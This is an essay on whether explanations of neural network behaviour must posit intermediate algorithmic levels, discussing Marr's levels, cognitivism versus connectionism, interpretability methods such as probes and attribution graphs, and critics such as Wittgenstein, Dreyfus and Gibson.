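# Must explanations of neural network behaviour posit intermediate algorithmic levels?

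## What is an intermediate algorithmic level, and what would it be to lack one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that does a very large amount of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. An automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough, so no programmer designs how the program turns inputs into outputs.

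A neural network is easy to describe in two ways. We can name its task, such as adding numbers, sorting photographs or continuing a text, or we can list each arithmetic operation it performs. An *intermediate algorithmic level* would be a description between these two, which presents the network's work as a series of steps over meaningful intermediate results.

Philosophers and psychologists have long disputed whether explanations of intelligent behaviour need a description of this kind. Cognitivists held that only internal processes operating on representations could explain such behaviour. Their critics replied that seeing or speaking might happen without any such processes. For decades the argument was mostly about brains, which nobody could take apart and rewire at will. A researcher with access to a trained network, however, can read every number inside it and change any of them.

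### Marr's three levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr took a supermarket cash register as his example and distinguished three levels at which one needs to understand it.

The *computational level* covers what the machine does and why. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, mapping 3 and 4 to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should make no difference, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition, regardless of which numerals are used or which device does the adding.

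The *algorithmic level* specifies how the computation is done. It consists of a representation for the input and the output, and an algorithm, which is a procedure of definite steps for getting from one to the other. A representation, in Marr's sense, is a formal system that makes certain information explicit. The numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII all stand for thirty-seven, but the decimal numeral makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary numeral how it breaks down into powers of two. The rest of the information is still there, but it may take work to recover. For example, it is easier to see that 1024 is a power of two when it is written in binary.

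The *implementation level* covers the parts that carry out the algorithm. A child who adds from right to left with a pencil may carry out the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors. In a trained network, the implementation level consists of the numbers inside it and the arithmetic that combines them.

These divisions are not fixed. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, used four levels, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, observe that neural networks blur the distinction between algorithm and implementation, so an explanation of a network may draw on both.

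More importantly, Marr's definition of the algorithmic level is loose. It requires only an input representation, an output representation and some procedure between them, so a list of stored answers satisfies it. The dispute about neural networks is over a more demanding requirement, that the procedure pass through *stages*. A stage is a step whose result is a definite quantity that later steps use.

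### One sum, done three ways

Take 47 + 38 = 85, and suppose that a machine has to add any two numbers from 0 to 99.

The machine could store the sums for all 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs in a table and look up the entry for 47 and 38.

It could use the school method. 7 and 8 make 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 85.

Or it could use a set of partial rules that vote. One rule applies whenever the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 35 and 39. It votes for every answer from 80 to 88, the only possible sums. Another rule applies whenever the first number ends in 7 and the second in 8, and it votes for every answer that ends in 5. For 47 + 38, only 85 gets both votes. The same method works for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. If these numbers are split into twenty bands of five, the sums from any pair of bands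 fall within a run of nine consecutive numbers, no two of which share a last digit. So 400 rules about size, one for each pair of bands, and 100 rules about last digits, one for each pair of digits, are enough to fix the answer to all 10,000 sums.

All three machines compute the same function, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers alone. But only the school method contains a carry digit. The voting machine doesn't record whether the units add up to ten or more, and none of its steps uses that information. Unlike the table, it has partial results that one can state ("in the eighties", "ends in 5"), but they don't form a sequence in which one result feeds the next. Interpretability researchers use the term *bag of heuristics* for a system in which many narrow rules of this sort act in parallel and their summed votes give the answer, without any general procedure.

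Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, and these three do when they are damaged. Erasing the table's entry for 47 and 38 loses only that sum. If the school method's carry is stuck at 0, 47 + 38 comes out as 75, and the other 4,499 sums whose last digits add up to ten or more are also too low by exactly ten. Deleting the voting rule for numbers ending in 7 and 8 leaves 100 sums without an exact answer, so 47 + 38 could be anything from 80 to 88. The school method's steps also work for three-digit numbers, for which the table would need a million entries.

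### Why layers do not settle the matter

Every neural network computes in order, but that alone may not mean it has stages. A network consists of many small units, each of which takes on a number, called its *activation*, when an input comes in. Activations differ from input to input. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit's activation affects another's, and these stay the same from input to input. The units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer works on the input, and each later layer works on the activations of the one before it, until the network produces an output. One complete run is called a *forward pass*.

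Computing in ordered steps does little to establish an intermediate algorithmic level. An engineer could build the table of sums as a network with 10,000 units in one layer, each active for a single pair of numbers, and a second layer that turns the active unit into an answer. This network would have two layers but no carry. A trained network may be even harder to interpret. The numbers passed between its layers might not represent a carry, a size, a last digit or anything else a person could state, yet its output could still be correct.

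Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that, without some interpretation of what goes on inside a trained network, Marr's levels apply to it only trivially, with whatever lists of numbers the layers hold as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. This seems right, and it is a problem because every network has a forward pass, so calling that the algorithm doesn't distinguish a network that adds by carrying digits from one that looks up the answers.

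*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses Marr's levels for a different purpose, to analyse the methods engineers use to build and train systems. On this account, a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, is a choice at the algorithmic level. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but two networks of the same design can have different weights and do quite different things, so knowing the design is not enough to tell what steps either has learned to compute between input and output.

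He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give an example of a more informative claim, for a language model whose verbs agree with their subjects. "The model completes sentences grammatically" is a claim at the computational level, and "These neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural" is a claim at the implementation level. The algorithmic claim is that the model first locates the subject, then identifies its number, then works out the corresponding number of the verb. A model could get every verb right without following these steps.

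### How researchers look for intermediate results

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain trained networks by finding the representations and operations inside them. Much of their recent work concerns *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Its two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information within each position.

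Researchers usually begin with *features*, which are properties of the input or the task that the network represents in its activations. A single unit typically responds to several unrelated things, so a feature is often a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many units. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out one piece of behaviour, such as the features that together lead to one answer and the influences among them.

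A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. Given the activations for "the cat meows", a probe might learn to predict which word is the noun. Success shows that the information is present, but it is easy to read too much into that result. Davies and Khakzar explain that a flexible enough probe can memorize its task regardless of what the network contains, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the network. For example, the voting machine's inputs include a final 7 and a final 8, and a probe could learn that those two digits add up to more than 9. It would then predict the carry with perfect accuracy, even though the machine has no carry.

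Researchers have to change a piece of information to find out whether a network uses it. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see how the output changes. In *activation patching*, as Ku and colleagues describe it, researchers replace activations at chosen places in the network to test what those places contribute. If a network adds by the school method, changing its carry from 1 to 0 should change its answer from 85 to 75. Formal tests of whether a network runs a given algorithm build on changes of this kind.

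An *attribution graph* maps which features influence which others on a particular input. To draw such graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second set of units to imitate the multi-layer perceptrons, with only a few active at a time so that each is easier to interpret. They then trace influences through this "replacement model". The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why.

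Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed those features in the original model and activated features for California, the output became Sacramento. That is roughly what a stage should look like, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

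### What it would be to lack such a level

A failed search for stages may mean that the tools are poor or that there are no stages to find. Marr had faced a version of this problem before he wrote *Vision*. In the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (1977) divided information-processing problems into two types. Some have a Type 1 theory, a clean account of what the system computes and why, which can be stated before choosing any algorithm. Others may have only a Type 2 theory, because they are solved by a considerable number of simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

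Marr's candidate for Type 2 was protein folding. Many forces act on the chain as it folds. Only a few are decisive at any moment, but most of them are decisive at some point in the process. A simplified theory has to leave some of them out and therefore goes wrong. The most promising studies of the time ran detailed simulations that included all the forces. Marr thought that English grammar might also be Type 2, and he allowed for a spectrum between the types.

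For neural networks, the idea is that the shortest adequate account of how some network does its task might be close to the full list of its weights. But Marr was classifying theories of problems, and a machine can lack stages even when its problem has a clean theory. Addition has a clean theory, for example, and the table of 10,000 sums makes no use of it. Marr's warning about evidence applies more directly to networks. He cautioned that failure to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists, since a simple account can be hidden under many small details.

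### Existence, necessity and usefulness

People who disagree about intermediate levels are often defending different kinds of claims. The *existence* claim is that a given network, on a given task, has such a level, meaning that it produces intermediate results and later steps use them. Experiments can provide direct evidence for or against it. The *necessity* claim is that any explanation of the behaviour must cite such a level. This is much stronger, because finding stages in many networks would not establish it, and a single good explanation that doesn't cite such a level would refute it. The *usefulness* claim is that citing such a level helps people predict, repair or understand the system. This may be true even when the description is only approximate, and may be false when the stages exist but number in the thousands.

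Marr's position is less strict than his followers sometimes make it. He held that understanding a device completely requires understanding it at all three levels, but he added that some phenomena need explanation at only one or two. For example, the afterimage from looking at a light bulb has to do mainly with the physical mechanism of the eye. But an account of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, would satisfy few people if it mentioned only a nerve circuit with two stable states and left out the two cubes the drawing could depict. So completely understanding a system may require an algorithmic level even when explaining a particular behaviour does not.

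He and colleagues move between the claims rather quickly. They write that understanding a neural system ultimately requires all three levels, but they support this mostly by saying that each level contributes something the others do not. That is a good argument that the levels are useful, but it shows that all three are necessary only if we already assume that understanding requires the complete picture.

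The table of sums poses a problem for the necessity claim as it stands. "It looks up a stored answer" seems a good explanation of why the machine gives 85, and it mentions no intermediate result. A defender of necessity can reply that the claim was never meant to cover looking up sums, but must then say which behaviours it does cover and why explaining them requires intermediate steps.

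## Why did cognitivists think such a level necessary?

The cognitivists gave the fullest defence of the necessity claim. In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1978) described their position as roughly the view that intelligent behaviour "can (only) be explained" by internal cognitive processes, by which he meant rational thought in a very broad sense.

Without the word in brackets, cognitivism is the claim that explanations citing internal reasoning are sometimes good, which few people would dispute. The word strengthens this to the claim that no other kind of explanation will do. The cognitivists had several strong arguments, but most of them support the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

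### Explaining a whole by the jobs of its parts

Haugeland thought cognitivist explanations differ in kind from those of mathematical physics because they don't rely mainly on equations relating quantities, and they treat a system's inner states as meaningful. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied in *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978) that Haugeland's paper had convinced him he had long been a cognitivist. In an earlier draft, though, McCarthy (1977) remarked that equations don't describe most of digestion or the habits of bees either.

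Haugeland's model was the *systematic explanation*, which accounts for what a system can do by specifying each part's job and how the parts work together. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, says Haugeland conceived of each part as an "intentional black box", which takes in and gives out meaningful messages of a limited kind and has no other real link to the other boxes. A chess machine might have one box that generates possible moves, another that scores the strength of each move, and a third that determines when a good enough move has turned up. Scoring the moves is a stage because the third box can use the score regardless of how the second computed it.

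Haugeland considered holograms as a possible exception. A hologram is a plate that records how light waves from an object interfere with a second beam of light. With the right lenses, it can recognise patterns. If light from a page of text passes through a plate recorded from the letter R, bright spots appear wherever the page has an R. The physics of waves explains this. The whole plate contributes to finding every R, and no region detects the upright stroke and then triggers another to detect the leg. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Karl Pribram and others took seriously the idea that memory works holographically. If brains recognise faces in a similar way, then face recognition has an explanation, but not a systematic one.

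Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, described a scheme of levels in 1982. The hardware is at the bottom, and the program, which stores and manipulates symbols, is above it. The top level is knowledge, where we can predict what a system will do from its goals and what it knows, without knowing anything about its program. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will move its queen when the queen is under attack.

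However, Newell had already made a much bolder claim with Herbert Simon. They hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Chalmers 1992, *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*). A symbol in this sense stands for something and has no smaller meaningful parts, such as ELEPHANT in a computer program, and symbols combine into larger expressions. This hypothesis is about as strong as cognitivism gets, but it needed arguments to support it.

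### A pattern that different hardware can share

One argument starts from the fact that very different physical systems can do the same thing. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) illustrates this with peg solitaire. The board has 33 holes, with a peg in every hole except the middle one. A player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg jumped over, trying to finish with a single peg in the middle.

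Haugeland then describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes, in which the player moves certain sets of three dominoes from basket to basket. It is the same game as peg solitaire, though it looks nothing like it. Each domino corresponds to a hole, and a domino in the first basket corresponds to a peg in that hole. Every position and every legal move in one game has a counterpart in the other. If a position is hopeless with pegs, its counterpart is hopeless with dominoes, for the same reason. An account of only the wood and plastic would leave out this equivalence entirely.

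McCarthy's draft similarly argues that a person may know all about the gates and latches that make up a computer and still not know what they need to know about computers. Numbers can be represented by strings of beads, but an expert on beads may still be puzzled by Fermat's last theorem.

This is a good argument for having some level above the hardware, but it doesn't show that the level has to be algorithmic. The table of sums, the school method and the voting machine all add, and Marr's computational level already captures that similarity. The two games have much more in common, because they match at every position. To show that two brains, or a brain and a computer, are alike in this stronger sense, cognitivists needed evidence about what happens between the input and the output.

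### Timing the steps

Reaction times seemed to provide it. *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) describes a famous experiment in which eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed an object made of ten cubes joined face to face, with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object at different angles. The other half showed an object and its mirror image, also at different angles, so that participants couldn't answer by spotting a feature that only one object had. They pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and got 96.8% of the answers right.

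For pairs showing the same object, the time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the two drawings, from about 1 second at zero degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. On average, each extra 60 degrees took about a second. Turns in depth took no longer than turns in the plane of the page, even though a turn in depth greatly changes the arrangement of the drawing's lines and a turn in the plane leaves it the same. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

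Another procedure would give the same answers. A machine could describe each object as a route along its cubes, such as "three forward, turn left, two forward, turn up", and compare the two routes. This would also detect mirror images, since left and right would swap. But comparing two routes shouldn't take any longer when the objects are further apart in angle. The straight-line relation between response time and angle therefore favours rotation, even though both procedures compute the same function, and the argument from hardware lacked this kind of evidence.

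However, the intermediate results it points to may not be the kind cognitivists wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these findings suggested that some thinking uses analog representations, which posed a difficulty, though perhaps not an insurmountable one, for the model of the mind as a digital computer. An object turning smoothly passes through intermediate orientations, but not obviously through discrete steps.

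Psychologists also disagreed about how much behaviour could show. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data cannot distinguish one theory of mental representation from another, because a different representation, paired with a suitably different process, could produce the same behaviour. For instance, the route-comparing machine could find its answer at once and then wait one second for every 60 degrees of difference. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support this conclusion, and that two theories don't deserve equal credit just because both can be made to fit the data.

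Hayes-Roth seems right that rotation deserves credit for predicting those delays, which anyone else would build into a model only to copy the result. This makes rotation the best available explanation, but it doesn't show that no other is possible. The method also transfers badly to neural networks. A standard image network does the same amount of arithmetic in a forward pass whatever the angle between the objects, so we can't infer its procedure from its running time.

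### Explaining thought without a thinker inside

The argument that comes closest to showing necessity starts from the requirement that an explanation of intelligence must not presuppose intelligence. Haugeland explains in *Semantic engines* that good reasoning depends on what our thoughts mean, so it seems that something in the head must understand the thoughts and apply the rules of reason to them. But if that something is a little person, or *homunculus*, the theory explains thinking by appealing to another thinker, whose own thinking it leaves unexplained.

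Computers suggested a solution. A chess machine follows the rules of chess and rules of thumb for picking sensible moves. We can explain its play partly by citing those rules, without supposing it has a small chess player inside. Dividing a system into parts helps because each part has an easier job than the whole. We can keep dividing the parts until the jobs are so simple that a switch can do them.

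Positing such a level is clearly one way to avoid the homunculus, but cognitivists needed it to be the only way. A hologram can find the letter R without containing a little reader, and you can list all of a network's weights and activations without mentioning a thinker. The low-level account therefore doesn't presuppose a homunculus, so if it is flawed, it must be for another reason. The natural complaint is that it shows how the network gets its answer but not why the answer is right.

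That is a fair complaint about a list of weights. But we can explain why the voting machine is always right without describing a series of steps. The two rules that apply to any pair of numbers always leave exactly one answer. A cognitivist could reply that this is still decomposition, because each rule is a part with its own function. That's true, but it makes the requirement much weaker. An explanation must then divide the work among parts, and the parts need not pass intermediate results to one another.

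There was also some doubt about whether minds come in parts at all. McClamrock discusses the problem that almost anything might turn out to be relevant when a person is deciding what to believe. For example, learning what brand of coffee you're drinking could affect how you vote, if it shows that the friend who bought it, and who has been urging you to vote Republican, ignores a boycott you support. Jerry Fodor, one of cognitive science's leading defenders, concluded that the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it, which he called his "First Law". McClamrock thinks the philosophical arguments don't justify Fodor's pessimism, and that only the successes and failures of psychology will settle the matter. But if the question is still open, cognitivists can't assume that thought divides into parts.

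### Doubts inside the camp

Marr, himself a cognitivist, also conceded that some problems may have only a messy Type 2 theory. One of his examples came from his own work on how people tell visual textures apart.

The vision scientist Béla Julesz had a clean theory that people can distinguish two textures only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics of their light and dark points, taken singly or in pairs. But Julesz also found textures that differ in the statistics of pairs and still look alike. Marr proposed replacing the theory with a messy collection of grouping processes, which included seemingly arbitrary preferences, such as one for vertical or horizontal arrangements. He concluded that a theory can predict behaviour correctly most of the time even when the true explanation is "quite different in nature".

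Marr didn't expect everything to turn out this way. He advised researchers to start with things people do fluently, because he found it hard to see how anyone could do them so reliably without a sound underlying method. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since the table of 10,000 sums is perfectly reliable and works only by lookup.

In his published comments on Haugeland, McCarthy distinguished two kinds of cognitivism. *Competence cognitivism* holds that the output of a mental process is related to its input as a conclusion is to its premises. *Performance cognitivism* holds that the mechanism itself carries out a deduction. McCarthy accepted performance cognitivism for some mental phenomena and competence cognitivism for many more. He pointed out that if a brain gets a result too fast to have deduced it, that is evidence only against performance cognitivism. We could still describe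 a skilled action as what a reasoner would conclude, without supposing that any reasoning took place.

This is a large concession because competence cognitivism is a claim at Marr's computational level, and someone who accepts only that claim has no reason to expect intermediate steps.

### The past tense

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland supported these doubts with a neural network that learned to form the past tense of English verbs. Most English verbs add "-ed", as in "walked", but some are irregular, as in "went" and "sang". The traditional explanation is that speakers know a rule and a list of exceptions. The network had neither, and used the same set of weights to turn the sound of any verb, regular or irregular, into the sound of its past tense. During training it went through a phase of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs, as young children do.

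Rumelhart and McClelland were leading figures in *connectionism*, the movement that proposed neural networks as models of the mind. In 1984 Rumelhart had written that a single process ought to account for both the rule-governed cases and the exceptions, through the interaction of very many "sub-symbolic" processes.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince answered with a long critique in 1988. One of their examples, which McCarthy (1988) singled out in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, was the verb "high-sticked". English speakers say that an ice hockey player who hit an opponent with a raised stick "high-sticked" them, not "high-stuck" them, because the verb comes from the noun "stick" and so doesn't inherit the irregular past tense of the verb "to stick". But the noun and the verb sound the same, and the network's only input was the sound of the word.

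This is a serious problem for that network. Speakers evidently use information about a word's origin, which the rule-and-exceptions account can easily include. But this doesn't show that they apply a rule in a separate step. Another network could take the word's origin as an extra input and might learn to produce "high-sticked" with no more stages than before.

### Thoughts that come in families

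The most influential objection to connectionism was much more general. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) began by pointing out that connectionists also believe in representations. For example, a well-known network model of the Necker cube had units that stood for features of the cube under each of its two interpretations. The disagreement was about how representations are structured. In what they called a "Classical" system, a complex representation is built out of parts, as a sentence is built out of words, and processes operate on it according to how the parts fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist representations lack this structure.

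Cognitivists argued that thought needs such a level because thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that the nurse thanked the baker can also think that the baker thanked the nurse. This would be a coincidence if each thought were a separate item, but we should expect it if thinking either one means putting together representations of the nurse, the baker and thanking.

A related argument appeals to *productivity*, the ability to understand and produce an unlimited number of new sentences. "It's raining" can become "she knows that it's raining", then "he believes that she knows that it's raining", and so on. Even simple sentences are too numerous to learn one at a time, since 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs give 100 million sentences of the form noun, verb, noun.

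Productivity rules out a simple table of stored answers for language. Whether systematicity does too is harder to assess. The table of sums is systematic, since it has entries for both 47 + 38 and 38 + 47, but only because somebody filled in both. Nothing about a table requires this. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a Classical system is systematic because of its structure, which makes theirs the better explanation if human thought is as systematic as they supposed.

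Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that critics usually argued either that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people can be less so. Some of the evidence went against the critics. *Systematicity*, a comparison of human subjects with simulated networks, found that people generalised on the basis of structure alone. Two widely used kinds of network did not do so to the same degree, but a third kind, with built-in support for relations, did. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that other models had by then appeared as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they met it.

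Part of the reason is a challenge that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed to connectionists, who agreed that a network can carry out a Classical program, just as a set of transistors can. *Systematicity redux* puts the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a Classical system, it isn't an alternative to the Classical theory.

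The dilemma is less damaging than it appears, because it leaves out the possibility that a network could be systematic without implementing a Classical program. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this seem unlikely, but their argument doesn't show that it's impossible. Whether a particular network implements such a program depends on what goes on inside it, so its behaviour can't settle the question, however systematic it is.

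### Below the level of concepts

Some connectionists thought the symbolic description was roughly but never exactly right. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that the numbers in a network correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. A concept such as "coffee" would be a pattern across many units rather than a single unit. Smolensky hypothesised that intuitive thought has no complete, formal and precise description at the level of concepts, so exact laws would have to be stated at the level below.

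Smolensky still posited an intermediate level, between symbolic models and models of neurons. Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that subsymbolic theories still have representations and only "slice them thinner". McCarthy was more welcoming, and in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) he called the idea of a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to be worth exploring.

But Smolensky's view does threaten the kind of level that cognitivists wanted. If he was right, an algorithm stated in terms of nurses, bakers and thanking would only approximate what the system does. Many tiny features acting together would produce its behaviour, even where the algorithm predicted something different. Explanations would still mention meaningful things inside the system, but those things might be too numerous and fine-grained to form a sequence of steps that anyone could follow.

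The philosopher Andy Clark noted an accompanying change in method. Marr wanted researchers to work out what a system was supposed to compute, and why, before they looked for an algorithm. Connectionists tended to train a network until it could do the task, and only then study it to find out what it had learned. This order suits systems that nobody designed, and mechanistic interpretability follows it today. It also means that researchers can't assume at the outset that there is an intermediate level to find.

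### Symbols after large language models

The two sides debated again in 2010 in a pair of articles in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued that researchers should start with the problem a mind has to solve, and explain how people learn so much from so little by combining probability with structured representations such as grammars and logic. McClelland and colleagues replied that such structures are at best approximate descriptions of what emerges from simpler processes, and that building them into a theory could be misleading.

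Fifteen years later, *Whither symbols*, by Griffiths and four colleagues, argued that modern networks have undermined much of the old evidence for symbols in the mind. Large language models routinely produce new sentences. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early and small language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and the sentences were mostly grammatical. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that some of the evidence is anecdotal. The abilities are also imperfect. For example, a misspelling or a change of tone can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise withhold.

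The paper emphasises *meta-learning*, in which a network practises generalising by working through many small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and some new cases to try. Networks trained only on perfectly systematic data often fail to generalise systematically, but meta-learning has enabled even small networks to infer rules and combine them in new ways. These networks also match the varied answers people give better than purely symbolic models do, because people often use shortcuts that break the rules. Such shortcuts are a direct problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, which relied on human thought being reliably systematic.

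Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbolic systems still belong at the computational level, where they describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve. The networks showed these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems had generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. They argue that at the algorithmic level, a network is likely to be a more accurate model of human thinking than a set of symbols and rules.

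This is very close to McCarthy's competence cognitivism, and it leaves little support for the claim that intelligence requires symbolic steps. Nobody disputed that symbols describe the task well, and that doesn't show that the steps are necessary. However, the argument shows only that a neural network can behave in ways that once seemed to require symbols, not that it does so without them, because it may have learned to implement a symbolic procedure during training.

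Griffiths and colleagues accept this. They write that support for symbols at the algorithmic level will need either new kinds of evidence or a deeper understanding of how networks produce these behaviours by implementing symbolic systems. They describe early results that point in this direction, including parts of language models that specialise in copying, almost regardless of content, and circuits for comparing numbers. They add that such circuits are often brittle. For example, one that identifies who receives the drink in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" stops working after small changes to the sentence's grammar.

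## Why did critics say vision and language need no such level?

Smolensky and other connectionists thought that cognitivists had misdescribed the level between the task and the neurons. Other critics doubted that such a level had to exist. Their arguments were mostly about brains, and some apply better than others to artificial networks.

### Order out of chaos

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the most radical suggestion in a remark from the late 1940s, published posthumously as paragraph 608 of *Zettel*. He assumes that when he talks or writes, a system of impulses goes out from his brain and matches his words. But he sees no reason why the system should continue further in, towards the centre, and asks, "Why should this order not proceed, so to speak, out of chaos?"

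Wittgenstein compares thought to a plant that grows from a seed. The seed always produces the same kind of plant as the one it came from, but nothing in the seed corresponds to that plant, so someone who examined the seed couldn't tell what would grow from it without knowing its history. He thought speech might be like this. The words would come out in good order, but a scientist who studied the speaker's brain would find nothing there that revealed the thought.

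Scholars disagree about what Wittgenstein meant. According to McDonough's *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life* (2004), many commentators take "the centre" to be the brain. One of them, Colin McGinn, thought Wittgenstein was suggesting that the brain might turn out to be oatmeal. McDonough thinks Wittgenstein meant that the order in language emerges over the history of a living being, and that listing the being's mechanical parts would not explain that order. *A Gestalt-Model of Zettel 608* (2016) objects that the usual reading has Wittgenstein advancing a theory, which he thought philosophers must not do. It places the chaos in the activities of human life. *Spengler, Wittgenstein and the Emergence of Language and Thought* identifies the centre with human history.

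If any of these alternatives is right, the remark isn't about what happens inside brains, so it gives us no reason to doubt that they have an intermediate level. The usual reading does give us a reason, but it could mean either that nothing inside a speaker differs when the speaker's thoughts differ, or that something does differ but its structure doesn't match the structure of the thought.

Real seeds fit only the milder of these. Acorns and beechnuts contain different DNA, so a botanist can identify either without knowing its history. But DNA isn't a miniature plan of the tree, with a part for every branch.

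Brains don't seem to fit the extreme version either. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories from brain scans of people listening to them. Wittgenstein's point about history is still relevant here, since the researchers first needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person, and a decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Like a probe, the decoder shows that the information is present in the brain, but it doesn't show that the brain reaches it by orderly steps.

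The extreme version is false for an artificial network. The same input and weights give the same activations, so two different outputs always come from some difference inside, unless the program adds a random choice at the end. The milder version is possible, since the voting machine gives perfectly orderly answers although nothing in it corresponds to the carry. Connectionists could accept this milder version, and Mills (1993), in *Wittgenstein and connectionism*, found many similarities between their views and Wittgenstein's later views on what it takes to master a language.

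### Between experience and neurons

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described two familiar ways to explain what happens when someone sees a chair. Physically, light strikes the retina and sets off electrical activity. In experience, the person sees something to sit on. Psychologists such as Ulric Neisser had added a third description between these, in which the mind processes information according to rules. Dreyfus accepted that brains are orderly, but he called this third description the *psychological assumption* and complained that researchers treated it as obvious when it was a hypothesis that needed evidence.

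Dreyfus thought the hypothesis seemed plausible partly because "input" is ambiguous. The word can refer to light, which has no meaning for the mind to work on, or to a chair as a person experiences it, which is already meaningful and leaves nothing to process. He also warned against inferring rules from regular behaviour, since planets move as certain equations describe without solving those equations.

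The warning about planets is sound. But the argument about input depends on the assumption that meaning appears only in experience, and there is some evidence against this. People recognise "doctor" as a word more quickly after seeing a related word, such as "nurse", than after seeing an unrelated one. The psychologist Anthony Marcel reported that this happened even when he followed the earlier word with a pattern that kept people from noticing it. Critics questioned whether Marcel's patterns had hidden the words, though later experiments with stricter checks also found such effects.

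These results suggest that the brain can respond to a word's meaning even when the person has no experience of the word. Dreyfus could reply that some neurons were merely exciting others. They surely were, but to explain why "nurse" helps with "doctor" and "frog" doesn't, we need to mention what the neurons' activity stands for. So there is some reason to posit meaningful states between the light reaching the eye and the experience. Whether those states form a sequence of steps is a separate question.

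### Picking up information from the light

The psychologist James Gibson set out the most detailed alternative in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). He was responding to the old problem of how we see depth when the image on the retina is flat. The philosopher George Berkeley had pointed out in 1709 that a point of light falls on the same place in the eye whether it is near or far. Most theorists concluded that the mind must add something to the image, such as a calculation or a learned association.

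Gibson thought they had started from the wrong stimulus. When animals move, the light reaching their eyes changes in systematic ways. As you walk towards a door, for example, the scene expands outward from the point you are heading for. Some relations in the light, which Gibson called *invariants*, stay the same as the animal moves and specify the shapes and positions of things. He thought the light also specifies *affordances*, the uses things have for the animal, such as eating or cutting. The animal picks up this information by looking and moving, without inferring anything.

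Gibson used *direct perception* to mean seeing something like Niagara Falls itself, as opposed to a picture of it. He denied that we see the real falls by way of a picture in the eye, the brain or the mind.

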